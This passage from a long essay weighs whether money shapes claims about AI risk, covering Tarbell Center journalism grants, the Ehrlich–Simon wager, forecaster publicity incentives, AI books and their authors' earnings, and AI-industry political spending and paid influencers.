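Donors can also pay for coverage directly. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and gives grants for stories about AI. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the center as close to the AI safety movement. In October 2026 the center promised newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the money can pay for new reporting teams, media ventures and series.

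Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR with the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton. NPR is to receive another $250,000 separately.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in donations to the centre since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave 89% and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, gave 8%. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. So Tarbell depends on one funder even more heavily than nuclear policy researchers did on the MacArthur Foundation.

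Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme of three months' training and then nine months in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Fellows learn about AI from an organisation whose donors are mostly safety-minded, then report on AI for readers who may never have heard of those donors.

Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is the harshest criticism of the centre, which it calls an "influence operation". By Dossier's count, Tarbell's grants average more than $7,600 an article and run as high as $20,000. In response, Tarbell cites its rules, which Dossier summarises. Under these rules, donors take no part in the journalism, an independent panel scores the applications, Tarbell's staff neither see nor shape a story before publication, and each funded article carries a disclosure.

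Dossier replies that an organisation that chooses which stories to fund doesn't need to edit them. Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree, and its guidance to applicants suggests subjects such as companies' safety pledges and AI's dangerous capabilities. Dossier describes this selection accurately, and the rules can't prevent it because they apply mostly after Tarbell has chosen a story.

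Dossier goes further and claims that the money buys coverage of AI as a "slow-motion apocalypse", but it doesn't compare funded articles with others. An investigation into whether a company kept its safety promises may not include any catastrophe estimate. Such investigations could also damage Anthropic, in which Coefficient Giving's main donor has invested, which counts against the theory that he funds journalism to protect his shares.

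AI companies also fund newsrooms. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI doubled its support for an AI fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. The new $10 million, the same sum as Tarbell's pledge, is half cash and half credit for OpenAI's products. A newsroom that relies on OpenAI's tools may be less inclined to call them dangerous, though nobody has shown that this happens either.

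In September 2026 the physicist and YouTube presenter Sabine Hossenfelder made a blunter accusation. Worrall (2026) repeated it in *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us*, on Watts Up With That, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science. The title gives only one side's account and doesn't specify the terms of the offer. Sponsors often pay presenters to cover a subject and let them reach their own view, an arrangement similar to a Tarbell grant. Paying someone to state a fixed conclusion would be much worse, but even that would show only that a sponsor wanted a presenter to raise alarm, not that researchers had changed their estimates.

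### Whether AI coverage leans towards alarm

Older studies of AI coverage found more promotion than alarm. *An Industry-Led Debate* (J. Scott Brennen and colleagues, 2018), written for Oxford University's Reuters Institute, examined 760 articles from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017) examined thirty years of New York Times articles and found more optimism than pessimism throughout, though fear of losing control of AI grew in the later years. Horvitz worked for Microsoft, which sells AI, but the British study had no such connection and reached a similar conclusion.

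Both studies predate ChatGPT, and coverage in autumn 2026 may well be different. A reporter who copied a company's announcement in 2018 was probably promoting a product, but in 2026 the announcement might be a warning about extinction. We can therefore no longer judge whether an article is reassuring by counting its industry sources.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Tarbell-funded reporters with their colleagues. Tarbell's scoring system would make a good one possible, because applicants who just succeed should be much like those who just miss. Researchers could collect what both groups wrote about AI in the years before and after the decision, hide the names, and record how often they gave a catastrophe estimate, how high it was and whether they quoted anyone who disagreed. If the groups wrote similarly before the decision and differently afterwards, the grants probably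 changed the coverage.

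## What books of alarm and books of reassurance earn

A negative word in a headline brings a publisher a few extra clicks, but a book can bring its author royalties, prizes and decades of interviews. Paul Ehrlich and Julian Simon are useful for comparing what alarm and reassurance earn because they disagreed in public for years and eventually bet money on the outcome.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The book sold more than two million copies. He also said he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000", which amounts to a probability of 50%. Simon, an economist at the University of Illinois, thought that when a resource ran short, people would find more of it or invent a substitute. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet that the prices of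 any raw materials Ehrlich chose would rise.

### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bought $200 worth of each on paper, at the prices of 29 September 1980. If the same amounts of metal cost more than $1,000 ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million in that decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the basket had lost about 58% of its real value. Inflation accounts for a good part of this loss. The price of chromium, for example, fell only from $3.90 to $3.70 a pound, but that is a fall of about 40% after adjusting for inflation.

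Simon was also lucky with the dates. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski tested the bet over ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Simon would have won only 38.4% of the time. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. But the economist Mark Perry found that a broad index of commodity prices fell in real terms between 1934 and 2013. The 38.4% figure is also unreliable, because ten-year periods that start a year apart share nine of their years, and a century contains only ten separate decades.

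Metal prices were a poor test of *The Population Bomb*. Ehrlich thought renewable resources mattered more, and said he had gone along with Simon's choice of subject anyway. His famine forecast is a better test, and it was clearly wrong. Famines in the 1970s killed far fewer than the hundreds of millions of people he had predicted, partly because farmers adopted much higher-yielding wheat and rice.

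Simon was also choosy about his bets. Ehrlich and Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who had helped to lower the nuclear winter estimate, offered him a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. They would put $1,000 on each trend getting worse over ten years. Simon refused because he said these were indirect measures of human welfare, like betting on the state of the running track instead of the athletes' times. He would have lost on 11 of the 15. In 1996 he bet a forestry professor that timber would become cheaper, and paid up a year later.

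### Whether the failed forecast cost Ehrlich anything

Being wrong doesn't seem to have kept Ehrlich from winning honours. In 1990 he received a fellowship from the MacArthur Foundation, which was also funding nuclear policy research at the time, and a share of the Crafoord Prize, a Swedish award for fields that the Nobel Prizes leave out. The judges chose him before he lost the bet, but a decade after the famines he predicted should have happened. He won the Heinz Award in 1995, the Tyler Prize in 1998 and the Blue Planet Prize in 1999. In January 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* interviewed him about species extinction.

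Simon received nothing comparable, though winning the bet brought him press attention, including a long article in the New York Times Magazine that December and a 1997 profile in Wired. He joked in the profile that he couldn't even get a McDonald's, never mind a MacArthur. Princeton University Press published his main book, *The Ultimate Resource*, in 1981 and a second edition in 1996. No reliable public figure exists for its sales, so we can't say how far Ehrlich outsold him.

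Ehrlich was a distinguished biologist who had never written only about famine, and the Crafoord Prize recognised his research on fragmented animal populations, so it would be a mistake to read the prizes as payment for alarm. He has also defended the book, arguing that it made people take population seriously and that its worst fault was too much optimism about the future. His career does show that somebody can get a very public forecast badly wrong and keep his standing, which weakens the common argument that famous forecasters can be trusted because they have too much to lose. But he is a single case, and alarmists whose careers ended quietly are less likely to be remembered or written about.

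### Why publicity rewards a lonely forecast

Forecasters can gain by publishing unusual forecasts even when they privately agree with everyone else. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models this for economists who predict growth. All the forecasters in the model have the same information, and each knows what the others will predict. Employers pay them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from having made the best forecast. If several forecasters get it right, they share the publicity.

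Suppose 20 forecasters agree that next year's growth has a 10% chance of being 0%, a 20% chance of being 1%, a 40% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 3% and a 10% chance of being 4%. Being right brings publicity worth $100,000. If all of them forecast 2%, each can expect

40% × $100,000 / 20 = $2,000

whereas someone who moves alone to 4% can expect

10% × $100,000 = $10,000.

She earns five times as much, on average, from a forecast that she thinks is 90% likely to be wrong. Others will follow her until no forecast pays better than any other. That happens when two people forecast 0%, four forecast 1%, eight forecast 2%, four forecast 3% and two forecast 4%, since each then earns $5,000 on average. An outsider would think the profession was deeply divided, although all 20 people believe the same thing.

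Now suppose they all work for manufacturers who use the forecasts to plan production. Publicity is worth only $10,000 to these employers, and they deduct $2,500 times the square of a forecast's distance from 2%, measured in percentage points. Staying at 2% with the others brings an expected $200. Moving alone to 3% brings $2,000 in expected publicity but costs $2,500, a net loss of $500. Moving alone to 4% brings a net loss of $9,000, so everybody stays at 2%.

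The working paper behind the article tests this on 1,197 growth forecasts that 129 firms published in a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have to attract their own clients, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for economists at industrial companies. The independents also made the largest errors. Of the 38 firms with the longest records, only one was more accurate over the whole period than the average forecast.

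These results give no evidence of a bias towards gloom. The type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the average, but less than 1% of the variation in whether they strayed up or down. The results also don't prove that publicity caused forecasters to stray. Selection could explain it, since an economist with odd views may set up on her own because no bank would employ her. Some forecasters may also simply be overconfident.

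The model needs some adjustment for catastrophe estimates, because its prize goes to whoever turns out to be right, and nobody could collect it for correctly predicting extinction. Laster and colleagues also mention a looser idea, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card file where journalists used to keep phone numbers. A forecaster can become known as the permanent pessimist or the permanent optimist, and reporters who want that view will call whether or not the forecasts come true. This seems closer to how people become famous for their p(doom).

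Another difference could push the average up. Growth can turn out higher or lower than expected by about the same amount, so extreme forecasts roughly cancel out. But a low probability can be overstated by much more than it can be understated. Suppose ten people privately believe that the risk from AI is 5%. One becomes a regular pessimist on television and says 95%, and another becomes a regular sceptic and says 0%. The average rises from 5% to 13.5%, while the median stays at 5%.

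For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later helped found the Forecasting Research Institute, scored more than 80,000 predictions about politics and economics that he had collected from 284 experts over nearly two decades. The experts most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. People who explained everything through one big idea did worst, including some who, like Ehrlich, expected scarcity and others who, like Simon, expected endless growth.

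The correlation could arise because editors pick confident people with a simple story or because fame makes people overconfident. Most of Tetlock's questions were also about the next few years. His finding is a reason to discount the confidence of an expert who is on television every week, but it doesn't show whether her estimate for 2100 is too high or too low.

### AI books that warn of different things

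Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the permanent pessimist on AI. *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times profile from September 2025, opens with him telling the reporter that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing him. That month Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book-length version of their warning about superhuman AI.

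Sceptics have published plenty of books too. *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also wrote the critique of extinction probabilities discussed in the first section. *The AI Con* (2025) is by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. *More Everything Forever* (Becker, 2025) attacks Silicon Valley's hopes for immortality and space colonies as well as its fears. The table also includes two bestsellers that criticise the industry on other grounds: Hao's *Empire of AI* and *The Nerd Reich* (2026), which grew out of a newsletter of the same name.

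| Book | Main danger it describes | New York Times list |
|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Extinction | No. 8, hardcover nonfiction |
| *AI Snake Oil* | AI that doesn't do what its sellers promise | No placing known |
| *The AI Con* | Hype that serves big technology companies | No placing known |
| *More Everything Forever* | Billionaires deciding humanity's future | No placing known |
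| *Empire of AI* | The power of AI companies | Bestseller, rank not known |
| *The Nerd Reich* | Technology billionaires undermining democracy | No. 3, hardcover nonfiction |

None of these books is reassuring in the way Simon's was. The sceptics tell readers to worry about something else instead of extinction. Books that raise alarm about billionaires have done at least as well as books that raise alarm about superhuman machines, though a book's rank depends on what else came out that week. *If Anyone Builds It* reached No. 8 while competing with a poetry collection by the actor Matthew McConaughey and a memoir by Charlie Sheen, according to a copy of the list in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025).

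Bestseller lists are also a poor substitute for sales figures, and no public total seems to exist for any of these books. Publishers Weekly (2025) left *If Anyone Builds It* out of its top ten for the launch week. This doesn't contradict the Times list, because half of that top ten were cookbooks, diet books and self-help, which the Times ranks separately. Supporters can also raise a book's rank by buying early. *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong, celebrated the placing as something a large part of the community had "tried really hard to get to happen". At one point before publication, about 5,000 people had preordered the book.

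The nearest thing to a sales total is a forecast from Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold*, where people betting with play money put a 78% chance on first-year sales between 20,000 and 99,999 copies. The top of that range is less than a twentieth of what Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* sold, though his total built up over decades.

Critics disagreed about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The New Yorker and the Guardian listed it among the best books of 2025, according to the publisher's description on Apple Books. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found it less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, although a favorable review might have been expected from her magazine, Asterisk, which comes out of the effective altruism movement. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* accepted that a superintelligence could probably kill us but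 said the authors should have defended their other assumptions and hired a better editor. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) were more hostile. They too had a stake in the answer, because they run a company that aims to automate work, and they began by noting that critics accuse them of destroying the world.

The press has recognized both camps. Time magazine's 2023 list of the hundred most influential people in AI included Yudkowsky, but also Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor.

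### Who got the money

Soares and Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, have published more about their pay than most writers do. In *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?*, they say that they spent the whole advance on publicity and that the royalties go to MIRI, to repay it for staff time. Under their contract, they get a share of the profits only after MIRI has recovered most of its costs, which they don't expect to happen. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026) announced that they were giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

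MIRI (2025) reported to its donors that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had brought in. But both men draw their salaries from MIRI, which relies on donations, and they concede that the book might attract some.

If the book helped MIRI raise money, the effect was smaller than MIRI had hoped. That December, less than three months after the book came out, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. Donors gave just over $1.8 million and a matching grant added $1.6 million, for a total of about $3.4 million, less than half of what MIRI had spent that year. It might have raised even less without the book, and there was no recent fundraiser to compare it with. A large donor who read the book in October might also take a year to donate.

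Money from the book can't explain the authors' views, because several years before they wrote it, Yudkowsky was already telling people that humanity was almost certain to die. He and his co-author also point out that he has changed his mind when it was inconvenient. He founded MIRI, under another name, to build superintelligence, and decided within a year that this wouldn't automatically go well. But this is their own account of a change that happened more than twenty years ago. Changing his mind would be harder today, because he would have to disown a bestseller and let down an organisation with $10 million in reserves.

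Soares and Yudkowsky want readers to ignore these incentives and judge the arguments. They write that a biased person saying it's raining doesn't make it sunny. They are right, and they apply the rule to their opponents too, since they don't ask readers of their book to dismiss anyone for working at an AI company. But most readers can't check the arguments themselves, so it is reasonable for them to ask who is speaking and what that person stands to lose.

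No comparable account exists for the sceptics' books. Narayanan and Bender are university professors, so they probably don't depend on royalties, but Becker is a science writer and may. Nobody seems to have published the advances for these books, so we can't say whether alarm or scepticism about AI pays authors better.

The Counterfactual, a blog on AI policy, reports that *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the subject, took only $713,480 in American cinemas. That is roughly 64,000 tickets at the average price, and about 90% of the money came in the opening weekend. The small audience helped the blog author's argument that donors should spend billions on mass media, and the figure leaves out streaming and other countries. Still, the film had an Oscar-winning director, good reviews and 786 cinemas, so it would probably have sold more tickets if there were strong demand for stories about AI killing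 everyone.

### A sceptic's career

In 1997 Bjørn Lomborg, who taught statistics at Aarhus University in Denmark, read the Wired profile of Simon and set out with his students to prove him wrong, but decided that Simon was mostly right. Cambridge University Press published the English edition of the resulting book, *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, in 2001. Lomborg accepts that people are warming the planet, but he argues that the damage will be manageable and that money would often do more good if spent on other problems, such as malaria or childhood nutrition.

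The book made Lomborg famous, but in January 2003 a Danish committee on scientific dishonesty ruled that it misrepresented the evidence. The committee did not find that he had done so on purpose. The science ministry overturned the ruling that December, partly because the committee had not documented the errors. In 2004 Time named him one of the world's hundred most influential people. By then he had run a government institute, and he went on to lead the Copenhagen Consensus Center, which asks economists to rank ways of spending aid money. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate scepticism, reported that the centre paid him $775,000 in 2012.

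That is a good living for a man with an unpopular view, and probably far more than he would have earned teaching statistics, but it was insecure. The Danish government stopped funding his centre in 2012. In 2015 the Australian government offered A$4 million for a similar centre at the University of Western Australia, and the university gave the money back after its staff and students protested.

Lomborg took his position before any of this money arrived, so the money can't be why he took it. It could be why he has kept it, although one episode makes that less obvious. In 2010 he called for spending $100 billion a year on climate change, mostly on research into cheaper clean energy. This was news because a well-known sceptic sounded worried, and newspapers around the world reported it as a U-turn, but he maintained that he had been saying much the same for years.

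## AI companies' money on both sides of the argument

AI companies, their executives and their investors have far more to spend than Lomborg's institutes, which ran on grants of a few million dollars. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that they gave to political groups before the November 2026 elections. Some of that money backed stricter AI rules and some opposed them, so each camp can accuse the other of working for the industry. Sceptics say AI companies profit from warnings about extinction, and people who give the warnings say the industry pays for the scepticism.

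Both accusations became much more prominent after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Within days, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, called for slower development.

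### What a company could gain by frightening people

The sceptics' simplest accusation is that warnings of catastrophe advertise AI products, by implying that software able to wipe out humanity must also be able to handle a company's accounts. Marx's complaint that such predictions impress investors is an example.

Natasha Lennard (2026), a columnist at The Intercept, pointed out in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the executives' warnings came just as Americans of both parties were turning against data centres. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes, and said this holds whether or not the executives believe their own warnings.

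David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, suspects regulatory capture. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, reports that he used the term when he opposed the companies' call for a government-coordinated slowdown. Safety rules could help large companies by burdening smaller competitors more. For example, a rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would take up 0.04% of sales at a company that sells $50 billion a year, but 40% at a start-up that sells $50 million.

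Sacks has also blamed public distrust of AI on the donors behind AI safety groups, whom he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same figures and adds that the American share had risen four percentage points since 2022. Donors' spending on AI risk grew during those years, so if it was meant to increase distrust, it had little apparent effect. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum agree.

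A company could hardly pursue distraction and capture at once, because distraction is meant to keep regulators away and capture requires them to act. The distraction version also fits poorly with events that autumn. In October, a month after the warnings, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. Campaigns against data centres also continued.

The risk of extinction may not move people much. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised test in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Extinction came last for willingness to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. This is discouraging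 for anyone who hopes to win new rules by frightening voters with extinction. But Lennard could reply that a company that wants people to do nothing might be glad to have them discuss the harm they are least likely to act on.

### Fears older than the companies

Alexander thinks all three versions are "clearly false". He is not neutral, since he co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people whose conduct he cites as evidence, but most of his claims are easy to check.

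His best evidence is about Amodei, who discussed the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. A 62-page record of the conversation survives. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI companies. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

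So Amodei was worried about extinction and wanted companies to coordinate years before he had a company of his own. Anthropic's profits can't have created either belief. But his history also fits a selection effect, in which a person who thought in 2013 that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity was more likely than most people both to start an AI company and to warn about AI. His early belief doesn't show whether owning a company has since affected how often or how forcefully he warns, or which remedy he prefers.

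For several years, Altman and Amodei used fear less as they had more to sell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear sold AI. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023, when ChatGPT was already a huge success, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. Amodei published a long essay in October 2024 about how well things could go. A cynic could say that Altman needed fear in 2015 to attract donors and staff, and dropped it once he had customers. That also fits the evidence, but it is a different theory from the claim that fear sells AI products.

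Other executives who profit from AI have dismissed fears about it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI models, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that year that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018. All four had a lot to gain from an AI boom, so if warning of catastrophe helps sell AI, it is odd that none of them did it. Perhaps it helps only young companies that need investors, while established ones have more to lose from regulation. Even so, the warnings came mainly from people who had worried about AI before they could sell it.

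### Outside experts and people who quit

Alexander next replies that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites the latest AI Impacts survey, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%. LeCun isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

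This shows that people who aren't paid by AI companies share the fear, but not that they are "just as worried", because Alexander gives no survey figure for company employees to compare with the researchers' answers. He also says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although he has just explained that Hinton quit a job at Google. Outsiders' opinions also don't explain why a company publicises its own, since it could sincerely share the fear and still find it useful.

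High estimates are harder to attribute to financial interest when they come from people who risked losing money. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI soon dropped its threat to departing employees' shares, so he did not lose the money. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, and he founded a nonprofit that warns about the danger.

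Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, though he had been there for only four months. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that employees must stay for six months to keep their shares when they leave. Coxon would have reached that point in about November, the month Anthropic joined the stock market. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. That is true of Anthropic, but he still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. He gains if talk of extinction makes investors keener on AI in general, but probably loses if it leads to the slowdown he wants.

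An employee who gives up shares that were probably worth a great deal is unlikely to be doing it as a marketing stunt. But the most worried employees are the most likely to leave in protest, so a few dozen resignations are weak evidence of what the executives or the thousands of employees who stayed believe. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but was afraid that competition would force it to. Leaving can also bring rewards. His announcement had 173 million views by late September, and a former insider who wants a job at a safety nonprofit now has plenty to choose from, though few of those jobs would match what Coxon gave up.

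### Costs, regulators and share prices

Alexander also argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be incredibly dumb, because the warnings hurt the companies. By late 2026 there was some evidence that they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Stopping releases probably costs Anthropic more than the training delay, because customers can't buy unreleased models.

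The delay is small compared with the danger Amodei describes. Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of two to three days. Still, an advertiser wouldn't usually hold back the product, and someone who only wanted rules for competitors would have no reason to go first.

Federal investigations are weaker evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs. But the investigation had started in the summer, before Coxon resigned, so the September warnings can't have caused it.

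The investigation counts against capture so far, because a company that had captured its regulators would not expect them to subpoena it. But Anthropic could be trying and failing to capture them, or hoping for a friendlier government later, so the content of the rules it supports is a better test. It endorsed SB 53, a 2025 California law whose heaviest duties apply only to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such rules burden Anthropic and spare its smallest rivals, which is the reverse of Sacks's theory. A slowdown agreed among today's leading companies would be more suspicious, because it could preserve their lead.

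Some people who worry about AI complain that Anthropic wants too little regulation. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses it of lobbying against binding safety rules and of mostly failing to support SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024. But Anthropic told the state's governor that August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. If Samin is even partly right, Anthropic isn't seeking the strictest rules it can get, though it might still like mild ones that it helped to write.

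The available evidence from share prices and valuations is mixed on whether warnings of catastrophe attract investors. Lennard conceded that AI shares had fallen during the September warnings, which weakens the idea that the warnings were meant to attract investment. Campaign Legal Center put Anthropic's value at close to $1 trillion in late September, and after two months of frightening headlines, the company was worth $1.5 trillion. But its sales and models were also improving, so the increase can't be credited to the headlines.

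An event study could test the advertising theory better. Suppose AI shares normally move by 1.5% when the whole market moves by 1%. If the market falls by 1% on the day of a prominent warning and AI shares fall by 4%, the market explains 1.5 points of that fall, and the warning or other AI news explains the remaining 2.5. If AI shares reliably did better than the market's moves would predict, on average over many warnings, that would support the theory. If they did worse, that would count against it. The study would need listed companies, so it could not have included Anthropic until November.

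### Who pays for the other side

The industry's largest political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, but they must name their donors. Related nonprofits can often keep their donors secret, so critics call their funds dark money. The table shows what is known about the main groups. Public First and Guardrails Alliance want stricter AI rules, and the other three want fewer or lighter ones.

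| Group | Known donors or links | Known money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway, Greg Brockman | Over $100 million at launch; $28.4 million spent by mid-October 2026 |
| Build American AI | Nonprofit arm of Leading the Future; need not name donors | A multimillion-dollar advertising campaign |
| Innovation Council Action | Two directors from David Sacks's firm; donors unknown | $100 million promised for the elections, which never appeared |
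| Public First | Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic, through a related nonprofit | At least $15 million for one campaign and $3 million for one candidate's supporters |
| Guardrails Alliance | Donors unknown | $1.65 million in new donations in October 2026 |

The sums groups announce are a poor guide to what they spend. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future and its affiliates had just over $20 million left in mid-October. That and the $28.4 million they had already spent total less than half of the sum announced at launch. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected, and Conway, an investor, said through an aide that he regretted giving at all. The group received no new donations in the third quarter.

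In the most expensive contest, the side that wanted stricter rules seems to have spent more. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that opposing him, which leaves about $13 million spent supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

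Little of this money pays anyone to say that the risk is low. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 video ad campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". The donors wanted to elect politicians who would vote their way, and were willing to tell voters whatever helped.

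Payments to influencers come closer to buying opinions. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) introduced Build American AI as a group that would advertise the industry's programme. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that by spring 2026 a marketing agency was offering people $5,000 for a TikTok video on the group's behalf. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) quotes her findings, including a sample script in which a parent has just learned that China is trying to beat America at AI and might get hold of her children's data. Two mothers with large followings posted videos in favour of American AI, which they labelled as advertisements without naming the advertiser.

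This is direct influence, since the client supplies both the money and the opinion. The script warns of a different danger rather than claiming that AI is safe, and it proposes building faster, as the Air Force did when it raised alarm about Soviet missiles. The safety side pays for persuasion too. According to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the group's campaign aims to persuade Republicans and other conservatives to support AI safeguards.

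Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* describes a larger operation, which had been running for more than a year by November 2026. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the article, followed shortened links in posts on X and found that they passed through a tracking address apparently used only by Urban Legend, a marketing company. He concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to promote articles on AI in at least two dozen campaigns. Most of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the administration's line on chips and China, and only three favoured caution about AI. One post mentioned Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment. It has many clients, and the links alone don't establish who paid for each campaign.

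Several of the promoted articles were by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action. He also publishes *The Dossier*, the newsletter that accused the Tarbell Center of buying alarming journalism. In its article *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he similarly accuses Humans First, a group that recruited conservatives to the cause of AI safety, of being a front for effective altruists. Readers of *The Dossier* would want to know about his advisory role, though it doesn't make either charge false. Sacks's firm Craft Ventures told Hashim that it neither donates to Innovation Council Action nor takes part in it, and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

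### Who spread the attacks in September

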